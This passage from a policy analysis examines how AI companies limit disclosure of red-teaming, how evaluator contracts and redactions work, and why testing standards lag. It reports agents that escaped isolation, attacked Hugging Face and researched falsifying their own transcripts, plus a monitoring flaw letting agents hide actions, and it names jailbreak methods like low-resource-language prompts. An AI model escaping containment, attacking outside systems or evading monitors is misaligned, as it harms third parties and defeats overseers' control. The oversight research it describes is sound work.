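None of the three reports included an example question from these tests or a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities. Reed and colleagues suggest security as a possible reason for both omissions. They suggest companies may also withhold questions to avoid contamination, and methods because they are commercially valuable. They think companies could publish one example with the sensitive words removed. The reports also didn't specify what results would have changed the company's conclusion, though that information would rarely help an attacker. The study covers only three reports and excludes red-teaming,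 so it is indirect evidence about the records discussed here.

The length of the secrecy is more suspicious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of Anthropic's bounty program for weapons-related jailbreaks, which forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without consent. They conclude that such agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. Anthropic could reply that an old jailbreak may work on another company's model, or on Anthropic's own after a small change. That is a good reason to keep the prompt secret, but a weak reason to hide that someone found a universal jailbreak or how long the fix took.

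The same companies accept much more openness about ordinary software flaws. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) reserves the right to disclose flaws in other companies' software without their consent. Google goes further in *Expanding Transparency* and will automatically publish reports about its own products if the reports earned a reward of at least $10,000, though it will wait at least 30 days after the fix. Embarrassment evidently doesn't always stop a company from publishing, at least where there is a strong norm and a reliable fix.

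Anthropic's own programs also differ. For hacking jailbreaks on Fable 5, researchers don't have to sign an NDA, can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company is more open here because the US government put pressure on it, not because hacking is less dangerous than weapons. Another plausible reason is that defenders can patch a software flaw once it is public, but have no equivalent fix for a new pathogen.

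Outsiders often can't tell why a company left out a particular detail. The Forum's tiers group methods that are too dangerous to publish with methods that are merely proprietary, so a company can follow the advice without saying which reason applies.

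## How contracts and redactions limit outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often see parts of a red-teaming record that the public doesn't, so they could tell readers whether a gap in a system card matters. But the company whose models they test usually decides what they see and often has a say in what they publish.

### Researchers without a contract

Anyone can open a ChatGPT or Claude account and try to break the model without an invitation or an NDA, but they have to accept the terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. A researcher who asked for bomb-making instructions to see whether the model would refuse broke the same rule as someone who wanted to make a bomb. The company could close the researcher's account or, in principle,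 sue.

Companies have suspended some researchers' accounts without a warning, a reason or a chance to appeal. A suspension can stop all of a researcher's work on that company's models, not just the study that triggered it. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers may therefore choose milder topics or share their findings only with people they know. They base this claim on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, which are decent evidence that the problem exists but little evidence of how common it is.

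"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Legal protection is of limited use without technical protection, because an automated filter can close an account before a lawyer looks at the case. Since attackers might claim to be researchers, companies could let trusted universities or non-profits approve accounts in advance, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

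In 2022 the US Justice Department issued guidelines against charging people for good-faith computer security research. But a chatbot that gives racist advice doesn't obviously have a security flaw, so the guidelines may not protect someone who tests for it.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour. Some of the same researchers wrote in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, though they relied mainly on their 2024 review of seven companies. Changes since then seem piecemeal. Anthropic's more open terms for hacking jailbreaks and the shared reporting system FLARE-AI both help, but neither is a general promise that researchers who study, say, advice on self-harm will keep their accounts.

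A safe harbour would also cover only models that the public can already use. Researchers who want to test a model before release, or with its safeguards off, need the company's cooperation, which usually comes with a contract.

### From invitation to publication

A company has some leverage at every step of an outside evaluation. It selects the evaluator and decides what access to give. The two sides agree on confidentiality terms, and the evaluator does the work. The company then reviews the draft and may redact it before anyone publishes.

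A developer that chooses its outside evaluators has leverage over them, even if it never uses it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) advises that developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the judgement to the developer. A small non-profit that wants to test the next model knows that the company doesn't have to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

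The access outside evaluators get limits what they can find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Limits on access are harder for readers to notice than redactions, because a missing test leaves no visible gap in a report.

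AI companies' contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent, according to Reuters, which saw one such contract. How much this restricts evaluators depends on what counts as confidential, and company lawyers have the same reason to define that broadly as they do trade secrets. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information readers need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

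OpenAI described its rules for review and publication in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Evaluators who independently tested a released model could publish without approval. Results from testing before release were covered by a nondisclosure agreement or needed approval before publication. OpenAI and the evaluator agreed on the excerpts that went into a system card, but OpenAI had the final say. In some cases, OpenAI wrote its own summary of the findings and showed it to the evaluator before release.

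An evaluator under these rules could try to get around the NDA by waiting for the release and repeating the test on the public model. This works only if the flaw remains and the test doesn't need a special version of the model. If OpenAI had fixed the flaw, the evaluator couldn't reproduce it, and the public might never learn it had existed. Other developers would want to learn from such fixes.

Some evaluators do publish their own accounts of testing before release. SecureBio, for example, has released reports independently of developers, including one on GPT-5.5.

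### The report on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, investigated from inside OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail the terms they worked under.

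On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. They also agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company was investigating itself. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded events the company described in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

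METR had asked for more in a proposal it published shortly before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggested removing parts of the data to see how the behaviour changed. The agreed scope therefore excluded some of the most important questions before there was a draft for OpenAI to redact.

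The first visit lasted two days. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attack worked but is a poor guide to what the other agents were doing. In its draft reports, METR noted the gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The investigators spent six days there in all. They talked to nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

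METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, mostly because there was far too much material for three people to read. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes. More time might have helped, but even a generous contract wouldn't have removed that problem.

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public. On paper, this would have allowed it to remove nearly every new finding. In practice it removed much less:

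- The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase others.
- OpenAI removed some context about how the unreleased model was trained and used.
- It also removed some figures and part of one agent's name.

OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason for all of these. The missing context about training is probably the biggest loss, because readers need it to judge whether other models are likely to behave the same way. It is also the kind of detail a rival could use. The paraphrases matter less, though readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says it sometimes wasn't sure what a passage meant.

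METR marked these redactions in the text and stated at the top of the report that, apart from those, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If METR and OpenAI had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, METR could have used this statement to warn readers.

The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers can't see those changes. In a footnote, they write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after a future incident, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for its openness and for sharing more data when they asked.

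Even with a better redaction clause that gave evaluators full control of the text, they would have a reason to be gentle if the company could decide not to invite anyone next time. Still, the report was hardly gentle. It described agents researching how to falsify their own transcripts, and it ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for the report OpenAI published the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

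### Promises in September, negotiations in October

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Both companies were referring to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff.

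Evaluators published their own minimum conditions the same month, in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, they asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The last request at least partly addresses the pressure that METR described in its footnote. A company can promise not to punish an evaluator for a harsh report, but it is hard to prove why an evaluator wasn't invited back.

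In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its main sources were two unnamed people who knew about the talks. They said the companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take proprietary information to rivals. One of them said the two sides had discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time.

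These measures might well protect secrets, but staff may say less to an evaluator when a colleague of theirs is watching. A ban on working for two companies at once would also make it harder for one team to run the same tests at both, which is one of the few ways to get comparable results.

The two sources said that on 5 October both companies were still asking for strict editorial control. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

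Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. This seems to conflict with Amodei's promise, since a right to approve a report is a form of editorial control. The approval right also applies to the evaluators with the least bargaining power.

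Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In September, Anthropic said it was still working out what Faculty's evaluators could see and how they would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical", but didn't say whether Anthropic would have to approve Faculty's reports.

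OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A right to redact is narrower than a right to approve the whole report, but how much narrower depends on who decides what is confidential.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 8 October three former OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, published a letter about being fired the week before. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

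Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not explain what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

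Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter, the three researchers said he had been careful to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang wrote that employees who worked closely with outside groups would now think they could be next.

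OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026). The company didn't say what else had happened. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

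Without more details, outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons both to dismiss someone for mishandling secrets and not to describe those secrets in public. But the effect on other employees may be similar either way. If they don't know what they're allowed to share, the safest choice is to tell evaluators as little as possible. The Hugging Face investigators relied on nine employees to explain how OpenAI had put its datasets together, which they couldn't have learned from transcripts alone.

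### A review with a less open contract

On 22 October METR and Redwood published a summary of other work that overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

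METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

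This was a security test, so secrecy was much more justified than in a report on a past incident. But that doesn't explain why evaluators couldn't say that OpenAI had removed something. They said they expected more transparency in future work.

### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company said it would give them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). It linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord of September.

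Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are the clearest. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control and whether anyone could detect it. Their access covers agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

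Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Readers might then see conclusions they can't check. But Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless it confirms the claim independently or gets a formal statement from OpenAI. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. If the logs are outside the agreed scope, it has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi, let it say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. There are fair reasons for this rule, since employees can be wrong or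 repeat gossip, but it gives OpenAI a lot of control over findings that depend on what its staff know.

The other three agreements differ a good deal:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, broader test of monitoring.
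- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. It won't be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

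Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI has a list of employees Apollo can talk to. If someone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might put off an employee with a complaint.

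Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) All three dismissed researchers also criticised the agreements. Balesni wrote that before he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more.

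OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, and the access goes well beyond a few days with a finished model. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Checking this is one of the main things an embedded evaluator could do that an ordinary tester can't.

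EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, researchers at Nightingale were warning that the access limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If so, Apollo's right to explain what it couldn't assess may be one of the most useful parts of its agreement.

### Redaction terms compared

| Arrangement | Who controls the text | Grounds for removing information | Whether evaluators may mention redactions |
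|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pre-release testing, as described in 2025 | OpenAI, through an NDA or prior approval | Not stated | Not stated |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Yes, in agreed wording and a summary statement |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring, October 2026 | OpenAI could redact | Sensitive information | Not independently |
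| OpenAI's standard practice, as told to Reuters | OpenAI redacts | Confidential information | Yes, if redactions are major |
| Anthropic with evaluators it already knew, as told to Reuters | The evaluator | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic with new evaluators, as told to Reuters | Anthropic may comment and approve | Not stated | Not stated |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI may request redactions | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

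OpenAI had earlier agreed to a monitoring review that doesn't match its description of its standard practice. Apollo's terms are better for readers than either, though it isn't clear whether Apollo can refuse a redaction request.

The last column matters because undisclosed redactions give readers a reason to distrust every report without a serious finding. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports and 20 contain a serious finding, but the company removes the finding from ten of those 20. If the evaluators can't mention redactions, readers see 90 reports without a serious finding. Ten of those, or 11%, had one removed, and readers can't tell which ten.

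If evaluators have to disclose every redaction, readers can trust the reports that don't mention any. But companies also redact harmless trade secrets. If they do so in 40 of the 80 reports that never had a serious finding, readers will see 50 reports with a redaction notice, and only ten of those redactions will conceal a serious finding, so a notice alone is a weak warning. Evaluators who can add that a redaction doesn't affect the conclusions, as METR did in August, can tell readers that the other 40 redactions are harmless without revealing any of the secrets.

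## How missing information delays norms and standards

A testing standard usually begins when one firm finds a method that works. Other firms copy it, and eventually a committee writes down the version most of them use. Each step requires some information from the firms' red-teaming records, though the firms don't always have to publish it.

### From one firm's method to a standard

Suppose a developer finds that its model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Gujarati, so the company starts testing in 20 languages. For multilingual testing to become a standard, other developers have to hear about the problem, try the test on their own models and find that it catches something. They then have to agree on roughly the same languages, number of attempts and definition of failure. A standards body can then write down what they agreed on, and an auditor can check whether a company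 follows it.

| Step | What people need from the record | What happens if they don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| A firm tries a method privately | Its own notes | The firm always has these |
| Other firms learn about the method | The scope, and the attack methods in general terms | They don't think of testing in Gujarati, or each discovers the problem separately |
| They repeat it and compare results | Prompts, testers' access, effort and the rule for judging success | They can't tell a safer model from an easier test |
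| Practice converges | Results from several firms, with the effort and fixes behind them | Firms copy the cheapest or best-known method, which may not be the best |
| A body writes the standard | Enough of all six parts to set a minimum | The text stays general, such as "test in relevant languages" |
| Someone checks compliance | The firm's whole record, in confidence | The checker can confirm only that the firm has a document about testing |

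Repeating a test requires the most detail. In its brief on early best practices, the Frontier Model Forum warns that small changes in wording can produce large differences in results. A model may respond differently to "How can I make an explosive device?" and "How do I make homemade fireworks?", although both questions test whether it gives out high-risk information. If a company reports only that it "asked about explosives", others can't repeat the test. But exact prompts are also the part of the record that companies have the strongest security reason to withhold.

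Most of these steps can happen without publication. Firms can compare methods privately, company staff can bring their own experience to a standards committee, and an auditor can read a record under an NDA. The Forum based its brief on interviews and workshops with experts from its member firms, who didn't have to publish anything first. But without published details, universities, small developers and most outside evaluators can't repeat the tests, and a standard developed this way will probably reflect what the largest companies already do.

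### The loop between secrecy and immature methods

Companies have a reason not to publish red-teaming results while the methods are immature, since readers may misinterpret a failure rate that depends on the number of attempts. But if companies keep their methods private, outsiders can't repeat the tests or correct mistakes in them, so the methods stay immature.

There is some evidence that a lack of shared norms discourages companies from disclosing details of their red-teaming, and better evidence that missing details slow the development of norms. When Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic were deciding whether to release their attacks in 2022, the lack of shared norms made the decision harder. They published anyway, so their case shows hesitation rather than secrecy. Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether companies had dealt with the risks found in red-teaming, and Chouldechova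 and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

The developers partly accept this. According to the Forum, high opacity "may make aligning on the necessity of certain mitigation measures more difficult". The Forum gives no data for this judgement, which concerns agreement on safeguards rather than on testing methods. Anthropic has addressed testing methods more directly. In a passage quoted in *Developments Toward Standardizing AI 'Red Teaming'*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, it wrote that developers may use different techniques against the same threat, or apply the same technique differently, which makes it hard to compare the safety of their systems. To help address this, Anthropic published an overview of methods it had tried, which suggests that it saw unshared methods as part of the problem.

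The complete loop is still an inference. Documenting it would require showing that a company withheld a particular result because its methods were immature, and that this delayed a standard.

Outside pressure can break a loop like this, but it's hard to predict how much is needed. The earlier example of five firms assumed that the drawbacks of publishing stay the same for each firm. Here they shrink as more firms publish results from the same method, because misleading comparisons become less likely. Suppose firms A and B will each publish once one other firm does, C once two others do, D once three do and E once four do. At first, nobody publishes. If a large customer persuades A to start, B follows, then C, D and E. But if C also waits for three others, the process stops at two firms. Outsiders can't easily tell which case is real, because firms don't announce what would persuade them to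 publish.

### The executive order's unfinished guidelines

The US executive order of October 2023 was the most direct attempt to speed up this process. It gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the federal government, which would have given officials information the public didn't have.

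Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) summarises a workshop the university held in February 2024 to help NIST with the guidelines. Elham Tabassi of NIST explained that the agency holds listening sessions with companies and the public, distils what it hears, writes measurement standards and helps people use them. This process depends heavily on what companies are willing to share. NIST had just set up a consortium of more than 200 organisations, whose subcommittees were to help write the guidelines.

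Hoda Heidari, a professor at the university and one of Feffer's co-authors, presented their findings on six industry exercises. She pointed out gaps in what the companies had disclosed and said their threat models were often very broad, covering, for example, any "harmful" behaviour. Companies may have wanted testers to explore every kind of risk, but without direction testers can end up focusing on the easy ones.

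The policy panel, which included staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, concluded that stronger disclosure and accountability policies would be crucial. It suggested an organisation for reporting AI flaws, similar to the emergency response teams in computer security. So people advising NIST on these guidelines named disclosure as a need, but they put at least as much weight on defining red-teaming and on testing whole systems, and they didn't claim that secrecy had caused the lack of standards.

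In 2024, NIST published AI 600-1, which lists generative-AI risks and suggested responses. But participants at CSET's workshop that December said red-teaming still had no best practices. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for red-teaming guidelines, almost six months after the guidelines were due. The revocation may well have slowed later work, but it can't explain why the field had no agreed method in December.

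### The unpublished exercise of October 2024

One of the clearest cases of missing red-teaming information involves the US government. In October 2024, researchers attacked several AI products at CAMLIS, a computer-security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Their report was never published.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public AI testing, set up the exercise. Humane Intelligence first helped to run an online contest open to any adult US resident, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers chose the CAMLIS red team from the 30 highest scorers and divided it into two groups. Four companies had applied to have their products tested. The red-teamers tried to produce failures in six categories of risk from AI 600-1 and judged how useful AI 600-1 was as a guide.

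The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, reports that about 40 researchers took part in the study over two days. That figure may include people outside the selected team. The targets included Meta's Llama model, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. The researchers found 139 new ways past the products' safeguards. For example, Llama shared information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks.

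The researchers also found that some risk categories in AI 600-1 were too vague to use. For standards, this finding may matter more than the 139 attacks, because a company or committee can use it to see what to fix in the guidance. NIST presumably knew about the criticism, since it was reportedly involved in the exercise. Other standards bodies didn't have the report, and publishing the criticism would not have helped attackers.

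The report was not published, but the reason is much less clear. One participant confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the group wrote a report on the vulnerabilities and that nobody published it. The participant points out that this was in January 2025, when the administration changed, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

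A former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to release similar studies even under President Biden. One anonymous participant suspected that resistance to work on diversity was the real reason. Another theory is that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction than in the harms the group tested. These explanations all rely on anonymous sources, and The Decoder reports them second-hand.

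In their October 2025 paper, Kennedy and colleagues still described the organiser's partner only as an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". They explained the design of the exercise but didn't list any of the 139 methods.

NIST withholds some information even though it doesn't sell a chatbot or compete in the AI market, so removing the commercial reasons for secrecy wouldn't guarantee publication. But it has published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, about a contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan and others.

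### A published exercise that still couldn't rank anything

The online contest before CAMLIS was part of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot. The pilot's report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), describes tests of seven applications from five organisations. NIST published it ten months after the change of administration, so the new government hadn't stopped every publication of this kind.

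The pilot used harmless stand-ins for private or hazardous information. In one task, testers tried to make a television guide reveal the plot of a show. The report includes the instructions, the fixed prompts and the questionnaires. Red-teamers had to state how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded and how much effort it took, which is more than most system cards disclose about human testers.

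Publishing almost everything let readers see the weaknesses in NIST's measurement, but the results are still hard to use for comparison. When annotators judged whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't decide 111 times. Excluding the undecided cases, 29% of the answers were yes. In a smaller set that NIST labels "calibrated", 49 of 267 answers were yes, or 18%. The difference may come partly from which conversations were in each set. NIST also warns that readers can't meaningfully compare its example scores for three applications, because the applications and tasks differ.

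### Government guidance starts with benchmarks

NIST's more recent draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers only automated benchmarks, an easier kind of test. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, asked for comments on the draft in January 2026, with a deadline of 31 March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". CAISI expects to write guidance on other types of evaluation later.

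An international group of governments made the same choice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explicitly excludes red-teaming, even simple automated checks of whether a model refuses a request. It also excludes tests of agents and assessments by experts. The network's ten members include the US, the UK, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) reported a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations in February 2026. The resulting guide came out that July and still cited AI 800-2 as a draft.

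Companies publish the most detail about automated tests, and governments have written the most guidance on them. This pattern is consistent with disclosure helping standards develop, but it is weak evidence that secrecy delayed standards for red-teaming. Governments give practical reasons for starting with automated tests. The network expects new outside evaluators to start with them, and NIST considers them especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. Automated tests are also easier to repeat, which could explain both why companies publish them and why governments started there.

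NIST's newest draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is broader. It presents a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments of almost any AI system. Each organisation adapts the method to its own needs, so two companies that follow it could still have very different tests.

NIST's request for comments, which closed on 6 October, also shows how confidentiality can limit a standard. NIST sensibly asked people to leave out proprietary information because it may have to release their comments to the public. But if a company learned from a confidential exercise that a method doesn't work, it can't easily explain why in its comment.

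### Work at ISO/IEC and in industry

The joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is working on two relevant documents. The first, ISO/IEC 42119-7, is about red-teaming itself. According to the catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, it will cover terminology, the choice of attacks, planning, and how to document and report findings. The committee registered the project on 15 April 2025. Both that entry and *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* from Germany's standards body (DIN) list it as an approved work item, which is an early stage, so it isn't yet available as a standard.

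Singapore proposed the second document, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers both benchmarking and red-teaming of generative AI. Two of its government agencies, IMDA and EnterpriseSG, announced it in April 2026 in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* as a way to make results more reproducible and comparable. ISO lists it at the same early stage, with a working group draft.

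*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a proposal that the British standards body BSI posted, describes testing methods as fragmented and inconsistent, and says that industry, including model developers, is increasingly asking for a standard. It doesn't attribute the fragmentation to a lack of disclosure, but secrecy might be partly responsible, since firms that can't see each other's methods are likely to develop different ones.

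The planned standard will also leave out specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. Success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts, so a standard without a minimum can make those rates comparable only if it requires companies to report how many attempts they made.

Singapore may be the best example so far of shared tests leading towards a standard. In late 2024, IMDA, one of the two agencies, and Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge on cultural and language bias across nine countries. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the challenge produced data for building benchmarks and identified gaps that the government then worked on. Singapore announced its proposed standard less than 18 months later. However, the announcement credits other Singapore projects, including a testing toolkit and a starter kit for companies, and doesn't mention the challenge.

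MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, is contributing to the same document. It describes reproducible, open approaches to evaluation as "essential infrastructure, not optional extras". This is a clear argument for openness, but it doesn't show that secrecy has delayed this standard. In January 2025, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web-security flaws, published a voluntary guide to red-teaming generative AI.

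| Work | Status | Obstacles its authors mention |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University workshop for NIST | Held in February 2024; the order behind the guidelines was revoked in January 2025 | No shared definition or best practices; withheld findings; missing details about fixes |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Published as early best practices | Immature measurement; opacity may hinder agreement on safeguards |
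| AI 800-2 from NIST | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 | Consistent practices are only starting to emerge |
| Guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Published in July 2026 | Leaves red-teaming to possible later guides |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Approved work item | None in the published scope |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Approved work item, with a working draft | Fragmented and inconsistent methods |

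### Other reasons for the delay

AI products change faster than committees can write standards for them. ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers systems that take in and produce text, but companies now also sell agents that browse the web and run code. By the time the standard is ready, many of the most serious failures may involve actions it doesn't cover. Fuller records from companies would help a committee notice such changes sooner, but wouldn't speed up its voting.

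Money is also a problem. The international network notes that outside evaluators often have few resources, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test that use less computing count as good practice. Secrecy adds to the work because every evaluator has to write prompts that someone else has already written. Publishing the prompts would reduce this duplication, but evaluators would still need money for computing and experts.

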